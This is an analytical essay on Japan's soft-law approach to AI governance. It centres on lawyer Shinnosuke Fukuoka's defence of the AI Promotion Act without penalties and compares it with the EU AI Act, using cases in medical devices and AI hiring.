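# Shinnosuke Fukuoka on Japan's soft-law approach to AI governance

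## Fukuoka's work and the guidelines Japan relies on

Shinnosuke Fukuoka is a Tokyo lawyer who advises companies on artificial intelligence and writes about how Japan governs it. Japan relies mainly on soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and self-regulation that steer conduct without being legally binding. The European Union chose hard law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, usually backed by penalties or orders, in its AI Act of 2024. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, but it contains no penalties, and companies still read guidelines to learn in detail what the government expects of them.

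Fukuoka is a partner at the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, with law degrees from the University of Tokyo and Duke University. According to the firm's profile page, *Shinnosuke Fukuoka*, Fukuoka also practices insolvency law and has represented Japan Airlines as debtor and a creditor in the failure of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. Fukuoka's books include a textbook on AI and data ethics (2022), a study of the legal problems of AI profiling (2023) and, with Matsushita, *Legal Risks and Countermeasures for Generative AI* (2023, since revised and expanded).

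Fukuoka has also sat on many government panels. Those for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) include the committee on contract guidelines for AI and data and the expert group on putting AI principles into practice. Fukuoka also belonged to the working group for the AI Guidelines for Business, the main document companies use today. METI's membership list for the group, *ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン ワーキンググループ 委員名簿*, lists eleven people, eight of them lawyers.

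The Cabinet Office then chose Fukuoka for its AI Institutional Study Group, as the group's membership list, *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿*, shows. The group's interim report reached the government on 4 February 2025, and the cabinet approved the bill for the AI Promotion Act on 28 February. *Read AI new law* (Fukuoka 2025), a newsletter explaining the bill to clients, sets out this chronology. Fukuoka is therefore partly commenting on the policy as one of its advisers. An adviser knows well what the ministries were thinking, but has less reason than an outsider to find fault with it.

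### The guidelines from 2019 to 2026

The government began with ethics when its Council for Integrated Innovation Strategy issued the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. The principles address society as a whole. The council named three values, with seven principles to accompany them: human dignity, a society where people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being, and sustainability. The text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, calls for an "AI-Ready Society" and for redesigning social systems, industry and governance to achieve it. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), businesses were to draw up and observe their own AI principles. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) also had its own guidelines, one set for AI research and development in 2017 and another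 for the use of AI in 2019.

Principles of this kind leave each company to work out alone how to apply them. METI (2021) took up that problem in a report on AI governance. The ministry reviewed the opinions of industry, its expert group and consumers. It listed "legally non-binding corporate governance guidelines" first under ideal approaches for Japan, ahead of international standards.

A working group under the same experts issued METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* on 9 July 2021 and updated them to version 1.1 in January 2022. The guidelines are for companies that develop or operate AI systems. They set goals for a company to act on and give hypothetical examples of how it might do so. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a white paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the 2022 version as the point where Japan confirmed its soft-law approach.

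ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and Japan held the presidency of the G7 the following year. Out of the Hiroshima summit of May 2023 came the Hiroshima AI Process, an attempt to agree on common rules for generative AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the package that G7 ministers endorsed on 1 December 2023. It has four elements:

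- an OECD report on generative AI;
- guiding principles, one set for all AI actors and one for developers of advanced systems;
- a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems;
- joint projects.

There are eleven principles for developers. A developer should look for risks and reduce them before release, and keep looking for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. It should publish what its systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose its risk policies, invest in security and, where technically feasible, help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance by watermarking. The others concern safety research, global problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The G7 added a twelfth principle for AI actors in general, on promoting trustworthy and responsible use.

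Guidelines of this type are voluntary. Habuka and Socol de la Osa class them as soft law and point out that nothing guarantees or enforces adherence. The G7 added a reporting framework, which began operating in February 2025, for organisations to publish accounts of how they follow the code. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, nine of them Japanese. That is not many, though few organisations build the advanced systems the code covers.

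In June 2023, Japan's AI Strategy Council told MIC and METI to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI. The ministries published version 1.0 of the resulting AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, replacing two sets of MIC guidelines and METI's governance guidelines. The preface to the current edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), gives the ministries' reasons for choosing soft law: legislation lags behind the technology, rules with detailed obligations might inhibit innovation, and Japan wants AI to help make up for its shrinking workforce. The ministries therefore set goals and let companies decide how to meet them.

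CSIS adds reasons that the ministries do not give. The Japanese public worries less than Western publics about AI someday threatening humanity, and precautionary regulation is hard to enact in the Japanese legal system. Most Japanese businesses, it says, also follow government norms by custom. Voluntary guidelines depend heavily on this custom because they provide no way to act against a company that ignores them.

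The Guidelines address three kinds of business: AI developers, AI providers (who build AI into a product or service) and AI business users. Public bodies count too. Private individuals and suppliers of data fall outside. Ten common principles apply to everyone:

- Each business should see to human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability in its own work.
- It should pursue education, fair competition and innovation together with the rest of society.

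MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), the Japanese outline, sets out further points for each role. Developers can change the model itself, so the ministries want them to consider its effects in advance, check training data for bias and document how they built it. Providers should explain to customers what the system is fit for and warn them about entering personal data. Users should use the system only as the provider intended and apply human judgement when an output affects how they assess a person. For all three roles, the ministries recommend a risk-based approach, matching the strictness of safeguards to the size and likelihood of the possible harm. Existing statutes, such as the one on personal information, still bind everyone.

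MIC and METI call the Guidelines a living document and cite agile governance, the practice of setting rules provisionally and revising them repeatedly as the technology and its risks change. So far they have kept to this practice. They released version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, and version 1.2 was still current in August 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

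The 2026 revision shows how quickly guidelines can be updated, since few legislatures could have made the same changes in a year. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by acting on their own, spread widely during 2025. By the next spring the ministries had defined them and described their risks, such as placing unintended orders or deleting the wrong files. They had also defined "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, and described its risks. In *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）のポイント*, a lawyer's account of the changes, Minoda highlights the new advice to build in points where a human decides and to give agents the minimum access rights. The ministries also changed some roles. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and then supplies the system now counts as both developer and provider.

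CSIS warns that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies, and that malicious actors will not follow them. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a briefing on the update, reports advisers' concern that the document keeps growing while municipalities and small businesses are only starting out. The ministries responded with a draft user's guide and a chatbot that answers questions about the text. Neither addresses malicious actors, who are left to the police and ordinary law.

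### The February 2024 lecture

Fukuoka gave a lecture on AI governance on 29 February 2024, while version 1.0 of the Guidelines was still a draft. The slides, *AIのガバナンス* ("The governance of AI"; Fukuoka, 2024), cover the subject from the standpoint of business and intellectual property. Fukuoka uses a definition from Hiroki Habuka, who was also on the working group for the Guidelines. Habuka defines AI governance as the design and operation of normative, technical and organisational systems by stakeholders at various levels of society, to keep the risks of AI at a level they can accept while getting the most value out of it. The Guidelines define the term in nearly the same words.

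From there Fukuoka separates ends from means. Governance has two ends: to raise the benefits of AI, through incentives and innovation, and to bring its harms down to an acceptable level, through control. For generative AI the slides list eight legal risks:

- infringing intellectual property, or not knowing who owns an output;
- violating rights of personality, such as privacy or the right to one's own image;
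- mishandling personal data;
- leaking secrets;
- relying on false output;
- discriminating through biased output;
- spreading fake news or malware;
- breaking the statutes that reserve certain work to lawyers, doctors or financial firms.

A business can deal with these by complying with the law, writing internal rules or making contracts. Compliance has its limits because some legal questions about AI have no clear answer yet. Fukuoka advises businesses to treat legal risk in such grey zones as one business risk among many and to put more effort into countermeasures as the risk grows.

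As an example of internal rules, Fukuoka used a template from the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body. It tells staff to take care before entering personal information or another company's secrets into a generative AI tool, and warns them that the output may be false, infringe someone's rights or not be protected by copyright. For contracts, his slides quote OpenAI's terms at the time, under which the customer owned the output and guaranteed that it had the rights to the input, while OpenAI could use both to improve its services. A client can therefore find out whether a supplier may train on its data, and sometimes negotiate this, without any AI statute.

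Fukuoka also sorted regulation in two ways. The first separates hard law from soft law, which includes the draft AI Guidelines for Business. The second depends on who does the regulating. In direct regulation, the state sets and enforces the rules; in self-regulation, companies make their own; in shared regulation, the state sets a framework and companies fill in the details.

Fukuoka uses Japan's law on the transparency of large digital platforms as an example of shared regulation. A platform company must disclose its terms to the businesses and consumers who use its platform. It can design its own procedures for treating these users properly, but must report on the procedures to the government. The government reviews the report, publishes its findings and can ask the Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, to step in.

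Fukuoka's other example is Article 35 of the Patent Act, which covers inventions that employees make at work. An employer may set the employee's reward by contract or in its work rules. Under paragraph 5, giving that reward must not be unreasonable, which depends largely on how the employer arrived at it: whether it consulted employees on the criteria, disclosed the criteria and heard employees' views on the amount. Paragraph 6 directs the economy minister to publish guidelines on these matters after hearing from an advisory council. The guidelines don't set a price for an invention, but an employer who follows them has a good defense if an employee sues, because the statute makes these the points to consider.

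Fukuoka closed by saying that no single tool, such as copyright law, can settle everything, and asked whether the important thing is to build a coherent arrangement that works best as a whole. The remark concerned intellectual property, but it also fits AI governance more broadly, since most of the eight risks have nothing to do with copyright. It supports using many tools but does not show that only a few of them should be binding.

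The slides also include a warning about soft law from a group of copyright scholars. A subcommittee of the government's Council for Cultural Affairs had drafted a paper on how copyright law applies to AI. The subcommittee acknowledged that interpreting the law is up to the courts, but it thought a statement of its views would help because there were hardly any judgments and people were worried. The scholars feared that the public would treat the draft as the only officially approved reading of the law and keep relying on it even as technology and social attitudes changed. They wanted the paper to state at the very start that it was neither binding nor an official interpretation. Fukuoka put the draft and the objection side by side and gave no opinion on either in the slides.

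Soft law in general carries this danger. A company with no court ruling to go by will follow whatever guidance the government has published, because that is safest. Once most companies do so, few disputes reach a court that could correct a mistake, and the guidance gains much of the force of law without a vote in parliament or a ruling by a judge.

Something similar may be happening to the AI Guidelines for Business. Kitahama Partners' *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, describes them as increasingly a de facto standard. The firm warns that if a business neglects risk analysis and its AI agent then causes an accident, the neglect may help establish contract, tort or product liability. This is a forecast, since there is still very little case law on the point.

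The employee-invention guidelines have less of this problem, because parliament required them and stated their purpose in the Patent Act. The AI Guidelines for Business have no such statutory basis, but the government's newer Appropriateness Guidelines of December 2025 are based on Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act.

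## Why Fukuoka defends an AI law without penalties

Fukuoka published the newsletter on the AI bill on 2 April 2025, eight weeks before parliament passed the bill. Critics were already complaining that a law without penalties would achieve little, and Fukuoka answers that penalties belong in other statutes.

### The argument in the newsletter

The government started from Japan's existing laws and guidelines and used the new law only to cover what they could not handle. The resulting bill resembles a basic law, a Japanese type of statute that sets out national policy and duties in a field and leaves detailed rules to other laws. Japan has basic laws on education and disaster response, for example. Fukuoka considers it natural that a bill of this type has no penalties.

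Fukuoka's main reason is that AI has so many different uses. A single set of penalties would have to fit a hospital, a car maker and a company that writes advertisements with a chatbot. Sector laws, which are binding statutes for one field that also cover AI used there, can balance that field's interests more precisely. Fukuoka's examples are the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act for AI in health care and the Road Transport Vehicle Act for AI in cars. Fukuoka also mentions that penalties might discourage innovation, but gives this less weight.

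Fukuoka therefore rejects the charge that the law is ineffective. If Japan regulates and punishes through sector laws, the lack of penalties in the general law does not show that it is ineffective. But Fukuoka concedes that some sector laws have not caught up with AI and hopes the government will update them. The bill requires the state to take the legislative measures needed for AI, which Fukuoka reads as covering sector laws.

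Given this concession, Fukuoka's reply works only for uses of AI covered by a sector law with penalties. For other uses, the critics are right, at least until parliament acts. The newsletter does not separately discuss general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and belong to no sector.

A law without penalties has one practical advantage. The bill defines AI broadly, and Fukuoka sees little point in arguing over the definition because nobody can be fined under it. The EU, by contrast, had to publish guidelines on what counts as an AI system.

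Fukuoka calls the bill a slight adjustment of Japan's soft-law policy. The law firm White & Case (2026) came to the same view in a client alert a year later.

### The interim report behind the bill

Most of these premises come from the February 2025 interim report by the government panels on which Fukuoka sat. The panels weighed penalties in their December 2024 draft, available in translation as the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report (Tentative)*. They reasoned that penalties make rules more effective because public bodies can compel companies to comply. But penalties may hold back the field, and they take longer to write because a rule that restricts people's rights must have a clear scope. Guidelines largely avoid both drawbacks, but may depend on companies choosing to follow them.

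The panels concluded that the state should regulate by law only where it cannot expect businesses to act voluntarily. In fields that already have a law, ministries should use that law first. The panels did not rule out new legislation, and wanted the government to consider regulating AI that seriously threatens life, property or national security. They also wanted it to review the system if existing laws cannot handle new risks.

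In the report, the panels thought a new regulation might have a chilling effect because Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that they could hesitate unnecessarily over new products. Their explanation is plausible, though they cited no study for it. But companies this careful about compliance should be cautious about guidelines too, especially if they treat guidelines as nearly binding. Penalties also matter most for companies that are less careful about compliance.

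The panels' own figures also complicate the case for a law without penalties. Only 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 34.6% in Germany. Among companies, the share was 46.8% in Japan and 72.7% in Germany. These figures come from a 2024 white paper and are now old. Japan fell behind when it had no AI law, so penalties for AI cannot have been the cause, though adding them could still have made matters worse.

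Public distrust may be part of the explanation. In a survey the panels cited, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought they could use it safely under current rules. The government gave this anxiety and Japan's slow progress in AI among its reasons for the bill.

### The EU AI Act as it stands in late 2026

The European Commission, by contrast, considers that existing law gives some protection but not enough for AI, partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly.

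The EU AI Act therefore applies across sectors and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, a middle level with transparency duties, and minimal. Most systems, such as spam filters, are in the minimal group, for which the Act adds no duties. General-purpose models have separate rules.

| What the Act covers | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Prohibition | February 2025 (AI that makes non-consensual sexual images: December 2026) |
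| High-risk uses, such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring | Risk management, good data, logs, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Chatbots and AI-generated content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking content | August 2026 |
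| General-purpose models | Transparency and copyright duties; risk assessment and mitigation for models with systemic risk | August 2025 |

The largest fines, for banned practices, are up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from these providers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines.

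The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI by sixteen months and those for high-risk systems in products by a year. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

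This gives some support to Fukuoka's doubts about regulating every field through one law. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already protects people equally well. The EU was already relying on sector law for some products. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to road vehicles, one of Fukuoka's two examples, because they are listed in Section B of the Act's first annex. The EU will instead write corresponding requirements into the vehicle laws.

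But the EU only postponed its high-risk duties, and it added a new ban in the same amendment. The delay shows that a general law is hard to put into practice, not that its duties are unnecessary.

Fukuoka briefly compares the two laws' purposes and calls the difference slight. The Japanese bill aims to improve people's lives and strengthen the economy, while the EU AI Act emphasises fundamental rights. A footnote adds that the basic direction probably does not differ much. The laws' stated aims partly support this. The EU Act also aims to improve the internal market, spread the use of AI and support innovation, and the Japanese law's basic principles recognise that improper use of AI can harm people's rights. *Japan's New AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Bird & Bird, also finds the two closer in direction than they first appear.

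The two laws differ much more in what they require of companies. A European provider of high-risk AI will have to keep logs and documents that an authority can inspect. Under the Japanese law, companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but Fukuoka regards this duty as largely a statement of principle.

### Two cases under both systems

Fukuoka names medical devices as an example but does not show how the rules apply to a specific product. The two cases below, which are not Fukuoka's, test the argument in an area where Japan has a strong sector law and in one where it has few binding rules.

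In Japan, software that checks chest scans for signs of cancer is a medical device, and a company needs approval or certification before selling it. Selling it without either is a crime that can lead to prison. The law has also adapted to software that keeps changing. Since 2020, manufacturers have been able to have a plan for later changes confirmed in advance, so they don't need to seek full approval again for each one.

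In the EU, the same software must already comply with the medical device regulation. From August 2028 it will generally have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties as well, unless the EU changes the arrangement first. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. For now, European patients rely mainly on device law, as Japanese patients do. The AI Act's duties on data and logging may later reveal some faults that a device review misses, but a Japanese reviewer can ask about the training data before approving the product. A penalty in Japan's general AI law would add little here, so Fukuoka's argument holds.

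Even in health care, though, sector law can lag, which may hurt companies as well as patients. In March 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, sent the Cabinet Office examples of rules that it said hinder AI. One example involved a system, developed in a publicly funded research project, that predicts behavioural and psychological symptoms in people with dementia with about 80% accuracy and suggests care to prevent them.

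Suppose an employer uses AI to score job applications and rejects the lower half before anyone reads them. Japanese law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment and limits what personal information an employer may collect from applicants, but otherwise leaves employers considerable freedom over whom they hire. No statute specifically requires the employer to test the tool for bias, tell applicants about it or explain a rejection. Even the equal opportunity law relies mainly on advice, recommendations and publishing the names of companies that ignore them. Fukuoka can therefore point to few penalties in the sector law itself.

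The government's advisers knew about this problem, and the interim report lists the screening of applicants by strongly biased AI as a concern. It recommends that the government study the situation while considering what to do. Susumu Hirano, a law professor who sat on the Study Group with Fukuoka, had pressed the point. His slides for a March 2025 talk, *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (Hirano, 2025), call such tools inaccurate, opaque and unaccountable. One example is a tool that predicted success at work for applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse at school. Such a correlation does not show a cause, and outsiders cannot check the method if the vendor keeps it as a trade secret.

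Hirano compared this with a 2017 case in Houston, Texas, where a school district had rated its teachers with a secret algorithm and dismissed some of the lowest scorers. The court held that teachers who could not reproduce their scores had no fair way to challenge them. A rejected job applicant has the same difficulty and usually knows even less about how the employer decided.

Under the EU AI Act, software that sorts CVs is high-risk. Its provider will have to use data that minimises discriminatory results, keep records and allow for human oversight, and the employer will have duties too. These rules do not apply until December 2027. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that tools already in use by then will largely be exempt unless their design changes significantly. In the meantime, the EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about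 European applicants, while Japan's data protection law has no equivalent rule.

Fukuoka's reply to the critics fails in this case, for the reason Fukuoka concedes. Adding a fine to the AI Promotion Act would not solve the problem either, because the Act places no specific duty on employers. Parliament would first have to decide what an employer must do, such as test the tool or tell the applicant. Employment law seems a sensible place for such a rule, and putting it there would fit Fukuoka's preference for sector laws. Bird & Bird report that the government plans to research gender discrimination in AI hiring, which is a first step at most.

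### The critics and the 2024 proposal

The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), an editorial from the Yomiuri newspaper group, called the planned regulation "lacking in effectiveness" three weeks before Fukuoka's newsletter. It asked whether developers would follow unenforceable government guidance. According to the editorial, some members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had wanted penalties for unscrupulous developers, but the government decided against them.

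The paper's examples include fake videos of famous people promoting fraudulent investments. It also describes a public consultation on energy policy that drew 40,000 submissions, about 4,000 of them believed to be AI-written messages sent in bulk by opponents of nuclear power. Fukuoka's reply works fairly well for the fake videos, since fraud is already a crime. It is much weaker for the bulk submissions, which no sector law obviously covers, and for a developer whose product makes the fraud easy.

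Keita Nakayama of Waseda University questions the assumption that a light law helps innovation. In a conference paper, Nakayama (2025) accepts that avoiding penalties may protect Japan's competitiveness, but argues that companies cannot tell from the Act what the legal limits are or what they must take care over, and that this uncertainty may hold them back. Nakayama also objects that the Act does not settle who is liable when an AI product injures someone. Bird & Bird see the same trade-off in the EU, where detailed rules make planning easier but become outdated quickly. The EU had to rework its bill to cover general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

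In parliament, the bill drew objections beyond its lack of penalties. The Communist and Reiwa parties voted against it in a lower house committee in April 2025, while the main opposition party voted for it. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) reports that the Communist member Tetsuya Shiokawa was concerned about weapons. The upper house committee asked the government, in an attached resolution that Nakayama quotes, to consider risk-based regulation if existing laws and guidelines could not handle new risks.

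The most developed alternative predates the bill. In February 2024 four lawyers and a professor, volunteers from a working group of the LDP's AI project team, published a draft "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) describes it as a private proposal to the project team, so it was not party policy. The draft targeted "frontier AI models", meaning especially powerful generative models. The state would have designated their developers, required them to test for safety and report on their compliance, and punished violations. This resembles the shared regulation Fukuoka described in the February 2024 lecture.

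In their slides, the drafters argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for such models. That argument soon weakened somewhat, because President Trump revoked the American order they cited in January 2025. They also argued that sector laws regulate what a hospital or a bank does with AI but may not cover the company that trains the underlying model, and this argument has held up better.

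The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024*, published that April, took a milder line, recommending voluntary action as the base, with soft law and only the minimum necessary hard law. A Cabinet Office paper from May still had a separate heading for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, and said that guardrails and innovation are not opposites. According to Cabinet Office minutes, three of the five drafters, Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, later sat on the panels behind the interim report. The bill that followed nevertheless imposed no binding safety duties on model developers.

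Fukuoka's newsletter does not mention the 2024 draft, and its argument about sector laws does not answer it. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a specialist in AI policy at Keio University, gives a better answer in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025). Yoshinaga agrees with Fukuoka that soft law works alongside binding sector laws. For example, firms that trade securities at high speed by algorithm must register and manage their risks, and the Road Traffic Act now permits highly automated driving under certain conditions.

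Yoshinaga then explains why companies might obey guidelines that nobody can enforce. They fear that refusing could damage their reputation, lose them government support and lead to stricter rules. Leading companies also help write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. This account is reasonable for large Japanese firms with long-standing ties to the ministries, but less convincing for a foreign model developer or a small company with no reputation to lose. However, Yoshinaga thinks foreign firms could also face restrictions or closer oversight.

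Yoshinaga admits that the system depends on trust and that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails. The Miami Herald reports that, after the Act passed, some in the ruling LDP proposed that the government study penalties for businesses that ignore its requests for information. This proposal is much narrower than the 2024 draft, and it would penalize a company for a specific failure.

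## What the AI Promotion Act lets the government do

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. Fukuoka had only the bill, and the enacted law supports most of Fukuoka's readings, but two do not match its wording. Most of the 28 articles concern the state's tasks. Only Article 7 deals with what businesses in general must do.

### A law of principles with a broad scope

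Fukuoka likened the bill to a basic law because it has articles on the state's duties, on a basic plan and on a body to carry the plan out. The Cabinet Office's *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), the drafters' briefing for the bureau that vets government bills, similarly compares it with other "laws of principle" and cites a 2014 law on health and medical strategy as a reference. Japan already had basic laws on science and on the digital society, but the drafters wanted another because the first covers only research, the second only the use of information, and neither deals with national security.

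Article 2 defines AI-related technology as the technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, and the technology of systems that use this to turn an input into an output. Fukuoka reads the definition as covering anything people normally call AI. According to the Cabinet Office briefing, officials were thinking mainly of general-purpose AI but also counted chips that speed up training and watermarks for AI-generated content.

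Fukuoka reads Article 10, on legislative and financial measures, as committing the state to update the sector laws. The officials described it more modestly, as a type of clause found in many statutes. Fukuoka's reading is possible, but the article sets no deadline and names no sector law, so it does not give anyone much power to press a ministry that leaves its own law unchanged.

### The duty to cooperate

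Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI are to try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Fukuoka notes that "must cooperate" is stronger than the wording on citizens' duties in the basic laws on education and disaster response, which call only for an effort. But Fukuoka still treats the duty as largely a statement of principle, because businesses owe nothing beyond cooperation and face no penalty for refusing it. The article is also vague and does not specify, for example, whether a company must answer officials' questions or how soon.

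Fukuoka thought that Article 8 placed citizens under the same strict duty, but the enacted text requires them only to endeavour to cooperate, as did the January 2025 draft. The error makes little practical difference. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, makes the opposite mistake in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, which describes the duty of businesses as one of effort only. One Asia Lawyers distinguish the two halves of Article 7 and add that the government may issue guidance under Article 16 to a business that refuses to cooperate.

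The Act does not mention foreign companies. According to One Asia Lawyers, the minister in charge told the lower house on 8 April 2025 that the Act applies to foreign companies that do business with people in Japan, for instance by offering AI in Japanese. The government later expressly included foreign businesses in its guidelines.

### Two sets of guidelines

Under Article 13, the state is to establish guidelines that follow the intent of international norms. Fukuoka wrote that this would give a legal basis to guidelines such as the AI Guidelines for Business. The drafters also gave that document as an example in their briefing, and added that future guidelines could count. They saw no problem with guidelines that lack legal force, because the international norms, such as those from the Hiroshima AI Process, do not require states to compel anyone.

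On 19 December 2025 the government's AI strategy headquarters adopted a new document, the Appropriateness Guidelines, under Article 13. The two ministries kept issuing the older AI Guidelines for Business separately, and One Asia Lawyers cite Article 13 as the basis of the new document only. Fukuoka's reading was therefore reasonable, but the older guidelines gained less from the Act than Fukuoka expected.

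The Appropriateness Guidelines contain no definition of "appropriateness" and no mandatory standard, as Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) explains. Each organisation is to decide what to do in light of its role and of what its AI is for. The ten considerations they start from are nearly the same as the ten common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business. They then set out five tasks for businesses and research institutes:

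- run AI governance that covers the whole life of a system and involves senior management;
- explain, within reason, the sources of training data and outputs, and tell users about the system's limits and forbidden uses;
- assess the risk of criminal misuse and develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- plan in advance how to limit the damage from a breakdown and recover quickly;
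- keep in touch with the owners of data and, for AI with great social influence, look for ways to share profits with them.

The last task bears most directly on a current dispute between AI developers and the owners of the works they train on. A week later, the Cabinet Office published a draft code on this subject, under which companies would either comply or explain why they don't. It was still working on the code in August 2026.

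One Asia Lawyers describe the three texts as layers. The Act sets the principles, the Appropriateness Guidelines give the general direction, and the AI Guidelines for Business are the practical manual. The Appropriateness Guidelines, which are newer, also include tasks for the state, local governments and citizens, whereas the business guidelines leave out private individuals. A company that wants to know how to restrict an AI agent will still find more in the business guidelines. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026) that the ministries began work on the next version of the business guidelines in October 2026 and plan to publish it in March 2027.

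### Investigating companies and publishing their names

Article 16 comes closest to giving the state power over companies. The state is to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, it is to give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Fukuoka describes these as things the state can do. The Act's wording is slightly stronger because it assigns these tasks to the state, but officials still choose which cases to take up.

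The study group that did the preparatory work for the Act had discussed why the state should collect cases. The Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of a hearing that Fukuoka attended, records that the telecoms company NTT favoured starting with soft law, gathering cases of actual harm, and turning the lessons into hard law where necessary. Several members also wanted to start from cases, though one thought that gathering them would be the hardest part. Another objected that soft law alone lacks force. The minutes do not identify these members, so Fukuoka's own position is unclear.

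Article 16 gives the state this work but few powers to carry it out. Under the Act, officials cannot search a company's premises or order it to hand over documents. They depend on the duty to cooperate, which a company with something to hide has the most reason to ignore.

The only sanction Fukuoka saw in the bill was publicity. Fukuoka wrote that, besides giving guidance to a malicious business, the state might conceivably publish its name under Article 16 to protect the public. Jiji Press (2025), in *悪質事業者名を公表*, had already reported on 20 January that the government planned a bill allowing it to investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not handle, give the business involved direct guidance and publish its name.

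The enacted article does not mention naming, and neither does the Cabinet Office briefing from the same month as the Jiji report. The briefing lists warnings about cases that may infringe people's rights, along with reviews of policy and existing rules. The English version of the government's one-page outline of the Act uses the word "announcement", but the Japanese version has only "provision of information", so the English is weak evidence for naming. Clifford Chance points out that the Appropriateness Guidelines do not mention naming either, and that nobody has clearly defined the "other necessary measures".

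The debates in parliament probably did not settle the matter. One Asia Lawyers cite a minister's answer there on foreign companies, but they rely on press reports about naming, as does the Future of Privacy Forum. One Asia Lawyers also describe committee resolutions that urge the government to protect trade secrets and avoid demanding too much disclosure when it investigates or guides a business.

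Fukuoka's cautious wording holds up, at least for warnings. Officials can hardly warn people about a dangerous service without naming it, and "provision of information" seems broad enough to cover that. Naming a company to punish it would be harder to justify. Unlike the equal opportunity law, the AI Promotion Act has no express clause on naming companies. It also has no procedure for hearing the company first. A company that lost business after being named could therefore argue that the government had exceeded its powers.

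### The basic plan and the strategy headquarters

Article 18 requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. Fukuoka wrote that the plan was due within three months of the law taking effect, but the Act sets no deadline for it. The supplementary provisions gave the government up to three months to bring the chapters on the plan and the headquarters into force. It did so on 1 September 2025, just inside the limit, and the cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December.

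Articles 19 to 28 create the strategy headquarters. The prime minister chairs it and every other minister is a member, which Fukuoka took as a sign that AI policy would no longer belong to one ministry. The headquarters drafts the plan and coordinates the ministries' work. Article 25 lets it request documents and explanations from ministries, municipalities and public bodies. It may also ask private parties for help when it particularly needs to, a provision the drafters intended for cases such as interviews with outside experts.

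The headquarters therefore has more influence over the rest of government than over companies. That could help Fukuoka's approach, which needs ministries to update their sector laws. A prime minister who wants this done now has a standing body in which to press the minister responsible. According to One Asia Lawyers, the headquarters had met five times by 10 July 2026, mostly that year to revise the plan and discuss strategies for particular fields of AI.

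Fukuoka expected the plan to show where Japanese policy was heading. The first plan puts promotion ahead of control. It aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and only one of its four basic policies is about governance. The other three are to use AI more, strengthen Japan's ability to build it, and adapt society to it.

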